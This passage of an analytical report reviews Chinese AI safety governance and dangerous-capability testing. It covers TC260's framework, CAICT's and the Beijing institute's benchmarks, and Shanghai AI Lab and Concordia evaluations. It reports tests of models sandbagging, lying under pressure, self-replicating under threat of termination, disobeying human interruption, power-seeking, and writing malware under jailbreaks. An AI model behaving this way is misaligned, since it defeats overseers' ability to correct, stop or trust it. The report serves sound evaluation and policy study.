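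Wang's account deserves more weight because the centre helped to draft the framework, and an official has little reason to invent a gap in the regulator's own work. Both accounts could be true if Li was describing the design and Wang was describing the practice. Wang was also talking about guardrails, such as refusals and filters, which are easier to test than whether a model can help to make a pathogen. If routine professional tests of guardrails are still missing, routine tests for that capability would be surprising.

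### How the framework grades risk

The 2024 version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework contained only the general idea of grading AI systems. In 2025, TC260 introduced three factors for grading them: what the system is used for, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five resulting levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors, and its principles call for measures that match a system's grade.

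This works reasonably well for a product. A chatbot that gives medical advice to millions of people should get a higher grade and more safeguards than one that recommends films to a few thousand.

Grading by use, scale and intelligence works less well for a model's weights. Suppose a hospital group and a lone extremist download the same model. The hospital's copy gets a higher grade because its use is sensitive and it serves many patients, yet the extremist's copy, with one user and no declared use, may be much more dangerous. The developer has to decide about release before either download, when it knows the model's level of intelligence but not its use or scale. That level is a poor substitute for a measurement of particular skills, because a model may be brilliant at mathematics and know little virology, perhaps because its developer filtered the data well.

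None of the framework's grades triggers a mandatory test or a binding limit on release. Measures are supposed to match grades, but the framework does not specify which measures go with which grade, and it has no legal force. A working trigger would be much more specific and might, for example, bar developers from publishing the weights of a model that scores above a given level on a given virology test.

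Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters wanted sector regulators to adopt and adapt the grading system. A financial regulator can do this for trading software, but general-purpose models and the risk that somebody will use one to build a weapon do not belong to any single sector.

TC260 is also turning the grades into a formal standard. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. In 2025, it was still recruiting drafters, who would then have to write the text, collect comments and get approval. As its title suggests, the standard is about applications, so it could make the grades more uniform without requiring anyone to measure a model's dangerous capabilities.

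### Agents

The longest appendix in version 3.0 is a nine-page risk management framework for agents; the grading principles take up three pages. According to the main text, agents need separate treatment because they may misuse or exceed their permissions, misunderstand their tasks, call tools that an attacker has tampered with, or act on corrupted memories. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called agents the main new concern of version 3.0 because their online actions can now have effects in the physical world (CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)).

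The CAC and other bodies had already issued joint guidelines on agents in May 2026. Under these, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk. These measures would make agents safer, but the duty to improve has no minimum standard, so it is hard for a developer to fail it.

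A guide published in June 2026 by Xinhua's website and CAICT is closer to a test, although it is not a TC260 standard. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026) describes five security levels for assistant agents, from basic compliance at L1 to resistance against advanced, persistent attackers at L5. Assessors review documents, check settings and try to break in. A high level means good protection, whereas a high grade on TC260's scale means serious risk. The guide's scale also measures something different, because an agent that keeps every intruder out could reach a high level and still deceive its own operator.

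### A yardstick without legal force

Wen said on state television that regulators could measure companies against the framework, though it was not mandatory. Wen added that companies that follow it will earn more trust from their users.

This gives the framework some practical influence. A company that has ignored the regulator's published advice may expect harder questions when the CAC reviews its filing, and a court deciding whether a developer was careless might also consult the framework. A regulator can use it to check whether a company has an emergency plan or an off switch, because the answer is yes or no. But judging whether a model gives too much help with biological weapons would require set levels of measured capability, and the drafters were still calling for research into the principles behind those levels.

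### Forerunner or substitute

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States has with its voluntary AI risk framework. Their evidence is that TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to implement version 1.0 in January 2025, four months after that version's release, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October. The standards for the whole life of an AI system that the press reported in November 2026 would fit this pattern. Sheehan and Singer also argue that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, since TC260 released version 2.0 at Cybersecurity Week and not at the United Nations a week later. Version 3.0 also came out at Cybersecurity Week.

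The labelling standards can also support a more sceptical conclusion. Version 1.0 both called for labels on AI output and warned about weapons of mass destruction. The labels became compulsory within about a year, but two years and two versions after Version 1.0, no Chinese rule required a test for the weapons risk. GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard behind filing, didn't require one either.

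The difference may be partly technical. Anyone can check whether a video has a label, but Sheehan and Singer describe the science of measuring AI risks as immature in China and everywhere else. A bad mandatory test might do harm by giving a dangerous model an official pass. Priorities seem to matter too. Concordia AI reported that, between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low governance priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding law. On that view, the framework may be taking the place of binding law, at least for a while.

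The CAC has still issued binding rules where it wanted them, such as those for companion chatbots in April 2026. The record suggests that guidance leads to binding standards in China, but mostly on subjects where the regulator already knows what it wants to forbid and how to check for it. Catastrophic capability does not yet meet either condition. The reports of shutdown refusals and escapes in version 3.0 may well add urgency. The clearest sign of a change would be a TC260 draft that names a dangerous capability, a method of measuring it and a score at which release must be delayed.

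## Tests run by state-linked institutes

Several institutes close to the Chinese government test models and publish scores, although no rule requires developers to act on them. CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, has the longest-running programme. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 with the industry alliance AIIA, whose secretary-general, Yu Xiaohui, is also CAICT's president. According to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the American think tank IAPS, CAICT's leading role in the alliance probably gives it a lot of influence over Chinese AI companies.

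### What CAICT's benchmark has covered

The first round covered a broad range of topics, including questions under headings that Jeffrey Ding translates as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". These seem to be the closest the benchmark came to testing for loss of control. They are a weak test, because a model can deny wanting power in conversation and still, when working as an agent, take permissions that nobody gave it.

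Later rounds were narrower. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tried prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input) and other attacks on seven language models and nine models that also handle images. The 8 May 2025 update covered only hallucination, or invented facts. In mid-2025, ChinAI's *Abandoned?* compared three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that CAICT's was the only one with regular updates. CAICT published results every quarter but did not attribute scores to companies.

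The published results have mostly concerned everyday reliability. In one hallucination test, all fifteen models made things up more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The round for the third quarter of 2026 tested sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sina's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) reports that 26 models gave in to the user 9.4% of the time on average, and the worst of them 25.5% of the time. Fourteen models were above 10%, eleven were below 5%, and one was in between. CAICT's announcement, as the press carried it, did not identify the models in each group.

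### Fifteen coding models

CAICT also tested models that write computer code, which Ding noticed after first taking the narrow updates as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking. The coding tests are the most relevant to catastrophic risk, because a model that writes malware on request could help with a large cyberattack.

In July 2025, CAICT released risk grades for 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It graded one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk. CAICT published the full results on 24 November 2025 in a report on AI safety.

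The tests used three kinds of task. In text-to-code tasks, the model writes a program from a person's description. In code-to-code tasks, it rewrites existing code, and in code-to-text tasks, it describes code in words. CAICT looked for both malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as malware.

Text-to-code tasks produced the worst results. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time against more advanced prompt attacks, and they resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose. Concordia AI reports that CAICT saw less potential for misuse in code-to-text tasks. The two high-risk grades therefore probably result mainly from malware that the models wrote from a plain description.

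The grades are hard to interpret if they combine malfunction with misuse, as the design suggests, because a model that writes faulty code is a worse product but also less useful to a hacker.

The 32.7% figure has a similar problem. A model produces working attack code only if it complies with the request and is able to carry it out, so a model that always refuses and a model that cannot program would both score zero. The difference is crucial for open models, because users can remove the refusals. Working code is also only part of a serious attack, which usually requires finding a way into a network and moving through it unnoticed. Still, CAICT measured whether an amateur ends up with something usable, which a refusal rate alone would not have shown.

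CAICT also worries about criminal tools built on open software. It cites KawaiiGPT, which spread on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2025 and took less than five minutes to install. An outside analysis that ChinAI quotes found that such tools help low-level hackers but are "technically underwhelming".

### Other findings from 2025

CAICT's November report also covers reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, which CAICT did not name, produced harmful content 200% more often under adversarial prompting, or three times as often, according to ChinAI. That increase would be much more alarming from a starting rate of 20% than from 1%.

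CAICT named DeepSeek R1 as the model it tested with Ant Group, a financial technology company. They found material from sensitive categories in 6% of the model's reasoning, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". A filter that checks only the final answer would miss this material. Researchers at Peking University found that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree, or even a string of random characters, could keep R1 reasoning without end.

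CAICT was also the think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. It ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, and rates data leaks from chatbots in some industries higher, at medium. This method is reasonable for risks with a track record, but it becomes circular for loss of control, because a low estimate of likelihood weakens the case for the tests that could correct the estimate.

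Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, since Yu had publicly stressed their importance. CAICT partly explains the omission when it observes that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones look more at whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

### Certificates and a second benchmark in 2026

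CAICT wrote in the foreword to a January 2026 governance report that safety testing was harder for AI than for traditional networks and data. That year it invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July. It planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards.

The round's five categories are models (including coding models again), the platforms on which companies develop them, applications such as AI smartphones, the use of AI agents for security testing, and infrastructure. Ding was particularly curious about an infrastructure test of the "AI coding autonomy rate". The test may measure how much of a product's code was developed in China, since "autonomy" often means self-reliance in Chinese industrial policy, though the name sounds relevant to loss of control.

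Certificates give companies a reason to take part and to prepare. They also make the results less representative, because a company that expects to do badly can stay away.

CAICT led the drafting of an industry standard on managing AI risks. MIIT approved it in July 2026, and it took effect on 1 November. The standard has four levels of risk. In the examples in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (Song, 2026), a risk is low if an organisation suffers a small financial loss or some damage to its reputation, and severe if a key part of its business stops or critical data leaks. This scale is useful for a bank, but it would be much harder to apply to a model that helps an outsider make a pathogen, because the developer's own business may be unaffected.

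On 13 July 2026, another MIIT institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, called for companies and experts to help build an AI safety benchmark, arguing that existing frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The methods include jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), stress tests and fuzzing (using software to send a model many unusual inputs).

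The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654, the national standard used for filing, has the same number of risks and categories, so the centre has probably adopted its list. If so, the new benchmark will use harder tests for the same risks but won't add weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. In July the benchmark was still a plan, with no results.

In December 2024, the Third Research Institute of China's police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, also published a security benchmark, DSPSafeBench, with the Chinese benchmarking group SuperCLUE. The benchmark includes jailbreak prompts.

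### The Beijing institute's tests

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the municipal institute led by Zeng Yi, tests for the dangers that CAICT leaves out. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the individual scores of 22 Chinese and American models on questions about 94 kinds of risk, and the benchmark is available online. Seven of the 94 are classed as catastrophic and existential risks, including self-replication, help with mass harm, and loss of control and power-seeking.

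For these seven, the researchers described a scenario, collected the model's answer and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether it was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for the newest model tested from each Chinese developer, and for two American models.

| Model | Average of all seven risks | Self-replication | Help with mass harm | Loss of control and power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
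| Doubao-Seed-1.8 (ByteDance) | 68 | 100 | 52 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 | 83 | 94 | 50 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 50 | 63 | 80 | 43 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking (Alibaba) | 43 | 87 | 6 | 48 |
| Kimi-K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 | 14 | 55 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 15 | 13 | 47 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 12 | 33 | 18 | 13 |

The Chinese models' results vary so much that country of origin explains little. Moonshot's average fell from 52% for Kimi-K2 to 27% for Kimi-K2.5, while ByteDance's rose slightly from one version of Doubao to the next. OpenAI's older GPT-4o, the judge in these tests, was among the worst, at 61%.

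The individual scores are imprecise. Nearly all the percentages for self-replication and loss of control are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 answers per model, so two or three answers can change a model's rank. How safe a model appears also depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe answers in the scenarios about loss of control and power-seeking, but failed 100% of a separate test of whether models obey a human who interrupts a long task. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rates on the two tests were 10% and 100%.

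The institute's tests of scientific risks also cover biology and chemistry. With jailbreaks, the share of unsafe biology answers from Chinese models ranged from 6% for Qwen3-Max to 61% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek's model tuned for long reasoning. The standard V3.2 was at 24%. Tong and colleagues take Speciale's weak results as evidence that better reasoning can make a model less safe, which fits CAICT's finding about the unnamed reasoning model. But Speciale did better than the standard version in the catastrophic scenarios, with an average of 37% against 56%, so better reasoning does not consistently go with weaker safety.

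Kimi-K2.5 gave unsafe answers to 28% of the biology questions when the researchers asked them directly, but to only 7% when they used jailbreaks. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 16% and 1%. Tong and colleagues suggest that ordinary scientific questions can get past a model's safeguards by accident. It's also possible that the automated judge marked harmless scientific answers as unsafe, or that the odd wording of the jailbreaks triggered the models' safeguards.

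These tests assess safeguards and propensities but reveal little about capability, because an answer that GPT-4o rates as dangerous can still fail in a laboratory.

A July 2026 test with a looser link to the state comes somewhat nearer to measuring capability. Dongbi, a data company, and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics put 313 high-risk science questions to 38 Chinese and foreign models, and used a library of 94,108 scientific documents to help judge whether the answers were accurate. *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* (Shen, 2026) reports that direct requests succeeded 7.6% of the time. The rate rose to 53.8% when the testers disguised the request as part of an innocent scenario and added examples. Of the models' answers, 55.1% were both fairly reliable and fairly open to misuse. Checking accuracy is an improvement, because a wrong recipe for a toxin is much less dangerous than a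 correct one, but it does not show whether an amateur could carry out the instructions.

### How rigorous the tests are

The table applies the seven questions about rigour to the two sets of tests with the most relevant results.

| Question | CAICT's coding tests, 2025 | Beijing institute's tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Malware and faulty code | Biology, chemistry, self-replication, loss of control and many others |
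| Effort to draw out capability | Requests by non-experts, advanced prompt attacks | Scenarios and questions, with five jailbreak methods in some tests |
| Red line | Four grades, with no stated consequence for release | Scores and rankings only |
| Timing | After release | After release |
| Independence | Separate from the developers, though CAICT helps to lead their alliance | Separate from the developers |
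| Publication | Overall figures, with most results anonymous | Scores for each named model, and the benchmark itself |
| Effect on release | None reported | None reported |

Concordia AI and ChinAI both describe CAICT's grades in detail, but neither mentions a bad grade delaying a release. The 2025 grades could hardly have done so, since the models were already openly available. A poor grade may have led Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu to improve a later model, but outsiders cannot tell while the results are anonymous. According to Secrss (2025), CAICT has promised to use testing to follow up the safety pledges that developers made through AIIA. This would give its results more weight if it published them by name.

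Anonymity probably helps CAICT to recruit companies, because few would volunteer if they might publicly rank last. But that is a poor reason to withhold the names of open models, since any tester can download those without permission, and the people who run them have the most use for the grades. CAICT needs the developer's cooperation only to test a model before release, when nobody outside the company has the weights.

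## Chinese research laboratories' measurements of dangerous capabilities

CAICT grades models but does not state what a developer should do about a bad grade. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, tells developers to suspend work on a model that crosses a red line. The laboratory released test results for 18 models at about the same time. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes these evaluations as building on global best practices, and the laboratory did use some foreign tools, including free testing software from UK AISI for its hacking puzzles.

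### From a threat to a coloured zone

The framework analyses a danger in three parts: the setting in which someone uses a model, the source of the threat, and the capability the model would need. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reports the test results, applies this analysis to cyberattacks. The setting might be a criminal group's anonymous servers or a network of hijacked computers. The threat might come from criminals who want to attack more targets for less money, or from a state with a private store of software flaws. The capability includes knowledge of computer security as well as general skills such as coding and planning.

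These parts should be considered together. A model that can exploit a well-known flaw adds little to what state hackers can already do, but it may make a less skilled criminal much more effective.

The authors derive two kinds of line from this analysis. Red lines mark outcomes they consider intolerable, and yellow lines are early warnings that mark concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to such outcomes. The lines divide models into three zones.

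| Zone | Position | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Between the yellow and red lines | Strengthen the protections and control deployment |
| Red | Beyond the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced |

The yellow zone is hard to apply to open models, because a company cannot control how weights are deployed once anyone can download them. A strict reading of the framework would rule out openly releasing any model in the yellow zone. Yet 13 of the 18 models in the first round were already open, and the laboratory placed most of the 18 in the yellow zone for persuasion.

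### Two rounds of tests

Eight of the 18 models in the 2025 round were Chinese, all from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Version 1.5 of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is dated 15 February 2026 and covers 13 newer models. Eight of these were also Chinese, but they came from six developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. DeepSeek had no model in the second round. The laboratory also builds models, but neither round included any of them.

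| Risk | What the tests examined | Zone in July 2025 | Change in version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles, attacking test networks | Green for all models | 17 more attack scenarios |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory protocols, hazardous knowledge, refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No new tests |
| Persuasion | Changing the opinion of a person or another model | Yellow for most models | Ten newer models, and a training method that makes models harder to manipulate |
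| Deception | Lying under pressure, underperforming on purpose | Green for most models, yellow for some reasoning models | Effects of flawed training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to follow the stated one | Green for all models | Agents that build up their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to another machine without supervision | Green for most models, yellow for some reasoning models | Scarce resources and threats of termination |
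| Collusion | Several agents cooperating in fraud | None assigned | No new tests |

No model reached a red zone in 2025. The overview in version 1.5 has no column for zones, so it does not show whether the stronger models of 2026 would fall in the same zones as the 2025 models.

### Hacking puzzles and attacks on test networks

One of the laboratory's two cyber experiments used CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles in which the player must find a hidden string of text, for example by breaking into a server. Each model worked in an isolated environment with standard security tools, internet access and only the essential information about the puzzle. It had one run at each puzzle, with at most 30 messages and three chances to submit an answer.

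The other experiment, PACEBench, comes closer to a real attack. Nine of its 15 scenarios contain a single known flaw, and three contain several computers that may or may not be vulnerable. Another requires the model to break into one network and use it to reach the next. The last two put a firewall in front of the target. A model had up to five attempts at each scenario, with at most 150 steps per attempt, and passed if any attempt succeeded.

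PACEBench gives 30 points for the single flaws, 20 for the groups of computers, 20 for the chain of networks and 30 for the firewalls. If the scenarios within each category count equally, a single flaw is worth 3.3 points, a group of computers 6.7 and a firewall 15. All the published scores fit these values. For example, a model that exploited four single flaws and nothing else would score 13.3, which is DeepSeek-R1's score.

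| Model | CyBench puzzles solved (%) | PACEBench score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-3-32b (Alibaba) | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| QwQ-32b (Alibaba) | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 22.5 | 41.7 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 22.5 | 38.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 22.5 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 20.0 | 26.7 |

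DeepSeek-R1 solved more puzzles than any other model, but its PACEBench score was less than a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Judging by the puzzles alone, the best Chinese model would have seemed as dangerous as the best American ones. The gap arose in harder and messier conditions. Models often failed to pick out the vulnerable computer among harmless ones, and this affected open models more than closed ones. A few models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, earned 15 points for getting past a badly configured firewall, but no Chinese model did.

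No model completed the chain of networks or got past the properly configured firewall. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-3-32b and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the first network in the chain but could not use it to enter the second. These failures fit the laboratory's conclusion that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

The results also depended heavily on whether a model could reason before acting. Qwen-3-32b solved 17.5% of the puzzles with its reasoning mode on and 5% with it off, so testing it only with the mode off would have missed more than two thirds of its measured ability.

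Liu and colleagues expanded PACEBench to 32 scenarios in 2026. They again found that models solved easy and medium puzzles quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form). They also had AI attackers and defenders compete repeatedly over the same system and reported that this improved vulnerability repair.

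### Biology and chemistry

The laboratory was least certain about biology and chemistry. It had models find mistakes in biological laboratory protocols and answer questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. The questions measured what the models knew and how often they refused inappropriate requests.

Troubleshooting is worth testing because written instructions seldom cover everything that can go wrong in a laboratory. An amateur with a correct protocol may still fail, and a model that finds the mistake provides some of the help an experienced colleague would. But the test covers only the written part of the work.

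Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said it would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment to claim more. This is a fair statement of the evidence, but it does not tell developers whether to control the deployment of a model that might be in the yellow zone. On a cautious reading of the framework, they should, which for an open model means not publishing the weights. The question was still open in February 2026, when version 1.5 updated five other risks but not this one.

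### Persuasion and deception

Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion in 2025 because they could change the opinions of people or other models in conversation. The worry is that models will persuade by unfair methods that work against the listener's interests, but the test counted a large shift in opinion as success. The result is hard to interpret because a good argument can also cause such a shift.

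In version 1.5, Liu and colleagues had models try to persuade other models, and found that newer reasoning models were much better at it than earlier generations. They also developed a training method that reduced the shift in the trained models' opinions by up to 62.36% without harming their general abilities. This training helps protect models from manipulation when agents interact, but it does not directly protect a person talking to a persuasive chatbot.

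The deception tests measured whether models under pressure made statements that contradicted their own beliefs, and whether they sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on a test to hide what they could do. Most models stayed in the green zone in 2025, although some reasoning models reached the yellow zone.

Liu and colleagues also tested for emergent misalignment, in which training on a small amount of bad material makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. They found that dishonesty spread to other subjects when only 1 to 5% of the data was flawed. Reducing the flawed share improved honesty only marginally. This result is particularly relevant to open models, since the people who adapt them may not check their data that carefully.

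### Uncontrolled research and self-replication

The 2025 tests for uncontrolled AI research checked whether models secretly worked towards another goal while appearing to pursue the one their developers set. No model crossed the yellow line. Version 1.5 covers a different problem. Liu and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's behaviour gets worse as it saves memories and makes its own tools. The agent may remember a shortcut that earned a high score without doing the task properly, or reuse a tool that contains malicious code.

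Reminding the agents to be safe gave only superficial protection against this. The researchers also followed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where contact with other agents did not seem to make them less safe.

The self-replication tests measured whether an agent could copy its weights, its software and the environment it runs in to another machine without human supervision. In 2025, most models were rated green and some reasoning models yellow. Version 1.5 added a scenario in which the agent has limited resources and faces repeated threats of termination, which makes the test closer to a propensity test.

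### Concordia's monitoring platform

The laboratory's reports describe models at two points seven months apart, while Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is meant to show trends. The platform's first report, from November 2025, tracked 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia's summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, calls the platform the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

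The platform covers cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control, and relies on existing benchmarks. Some measure capability and others measure safety, such as how often a model refuses a harmful request.

| Subject | Benchmark | Finding in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack knowledge | WMDP-Cyber | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| Exploiting flaws | CyberSecEval2 | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
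| Hacking puzzles | CyBench | Best score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| Troubleshooting biological protocols | BioLP-Bench | Four models beat human experts |
| Planning gene-cloning experiments | LAB-Bench CloningScenarios | Two models beat human experts |
| Understanding DNA and protein sequences | LAB-Bench SeqQA | Best model scored 71.5, against 79 for humans |
| Refusing harmful biology questions | SciKnowEval | 40% of models refused more than 80% of them |
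| Refusing harmful biology questions | SOSBench-Bio | 15% of models refused more than 80% of them |
| Refusing harmful chemistry questions | SOSBench-Chem | 30% of models refused more than 80% of them |
| Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | StrongReject | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| Honesty | MASK | Four models scored above 80, and 30% of models scored below 50 |

The four models that beat the experts at troubleshooting included o4-mini, which was also in the Shanghai laboratory's first round. This makes the laboratory's hesitation about the yellow zone look justified. More than twice as many models reached the 80% mark on SciKnowEval as on SOSBench-Bio, the other biology refusal test.

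Concordia combines each model's capability and safety scores into a risk index, which is high when a model has dangerous skills and weak protections. From one year's models to the next, the highest index rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

These percentages measure increases in the highest index reached so far. If the highest biology index is 50 and a new model reaches 69, the increase is 38%, even if every other model released that year was safer than its predecessor. Tracking the highest index makes sense for catastrophic risk, because an attacker needs only one suitable model, but it gives little information about the typical developer.

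Concordia also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. In a hypothetical example, model A scores 80 for capability and 90 for safety, B scores 70 and 40, and C scores 60 and 60. C is not on the frontier, because B is more capable and less safe. B is on the frontier, because the only more capable model, A, is safer. A is also on it, because no model is more capable, so being on the frontier does not necessarily mean a model is unsafe. Most of the models on the frontier in 2025 were reasoning models, which scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

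Trends differed between model families. The index stayed low in all four areas for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, it peaked early in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, then declined. It rose steeply in biology for Tencent's Hunyuan and in loss of control for xAI's Grok.

### What a refusal is worth

The two Chinese projects can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. In its puzzle experiment, the laboratory calculated each model's "safety score" as 100% minus the share of puzzles the model solved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved many puzzles, so it was rated one of the least safe models, whereas the Claude family was among the safest on Concordia's index.

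The laboratory scores a model as safer when it solves fewer hacking puzzles, so a more capable model will nearly always score as less safe. These scores therefore offer weak support for the 2025 report's claim that language models face an inherent trade-off between capability and safety.

Concordia's approach is more informative for closed models, which the public uses with their refusals in place, while the laboratory's is closer to what matters for open models, whose refusals can be removed. The decline in the indices of DeepSeek and Qwen is therefore less reassuring. Their newer models were presumably not getting worse at science and programming, so most of the improvement probably came from better protections.

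The same concern applies to the platform's next report. On 29 May 2026, Concordia AI announced that in the first quarter, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. This is plausible because a developer can train a model directly to refuse questions about pathogens, whereas honesty is harder to teach and check.

Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Real gains in capability probably explain part of the increase. But the best models had already scored about 90 out of 100 on two of the cyber benchmarks in 2025, leaving little room for growth on those tests, so new tests or a new scale may also have contributed.

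### How far the scores can be trusted

The main objection to both projects is that a benchmark measures only a proxy for the harm it is supposed to predict. Someone who correctly answers multiple-choice questions about chemical weapons may be unable to make a chemical weapon. Concordia calls honesty an "early warning indicator" for loss of control, since a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. That is a sensible reason to measure honesty, but a truthful model that ignored shutdown instructions would also do well on an honesty test.

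Shanghai AI Lab made a similar criticism of earlier cyber tests, saying that they led to "toy attacks" because they examined isolated steps and left out defenders. It built PACEBench in response. Its researchers also warned that standard benchmarks may underestimate a model's offensive potential. The gap between DeepSeek-R1's two scores shows that these benchmarks can also overestimate it.

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that their questions can end up in a model's training data. For this reason, the American security company Gray Swan keeps the questions private in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, but this means outsiders cannot check the questions' quality.

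In both cyber experiments, the laboratory also limited how much it did to draw out a model's skill. Models, including strong ones such as o4-mini, failed some puzzles because they ran out of messages, whereas a real attacker could let the model continue. Allowing more answer attempts would probably have helped less than allowing more messages, since 83 of the 90 successful solutions were right the first time. Neither experiment included retraining a model to make it better at hacking.

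The laboratory's general measure of capability has a less obvious limit. For each benchmark, it converts a model's result into a score between 0 and 1:

score = (model's result − lowest result) ÷ (highest result − lowest result)

On a test of graduate-level science questions, the results ranged from 25.2 to 77.8, and DeepSeek-R1 got 69.7. That is 44.5 points above the lowest result, in a range of 52.6 points, so its score was 0.85. If the laboratory had included a model with a result of 90, DeepSeek-R1's score would have fallen to 0.69 without any change in the model. The laboratory found that models with an overall capability score below 0.4 posed almost no risk on the hacking puzzles, and described this as a critical threshold. But 0.4 is a position within one group of models from 2025, so a developer could not use it to decide whether a new model is safe to release.

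The authors also set the red and yellow lines themselves. Shanghai AI Lab calls the lines preliminary, and no regulator has adopted them. Because the framework and the first results appeared at about the same time, outsiders cannot easily tell how firmly the authors had fixed the lines before they saw the scores. This matters most when scores fall near a line, as in biology, where a slightly stricter line could have put most of the models in the yellow zone outright.

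### DeepSeek commissions a test

The laboratory tested models available before each round ended, in July 2025 and January 2026, so its results came too late to affect those releases. Developers could still use the results for later models, and version 1.5 offers some practical help by describing methods for repairing flaws and resisting manipulation. But the laboratory has no authority over Alibaba or Moonshot, and a developer can ignore a yellow-zone result without breaking any rule.

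Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (26 November 2026) has a more direct link to a developer, because DeepSeek commissioned it. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and the two agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the results. According to Concordia, DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. A paid tester who hopes for more work still has some reason to be lenient, but the published findings are not especially flattering to DeepSeek.

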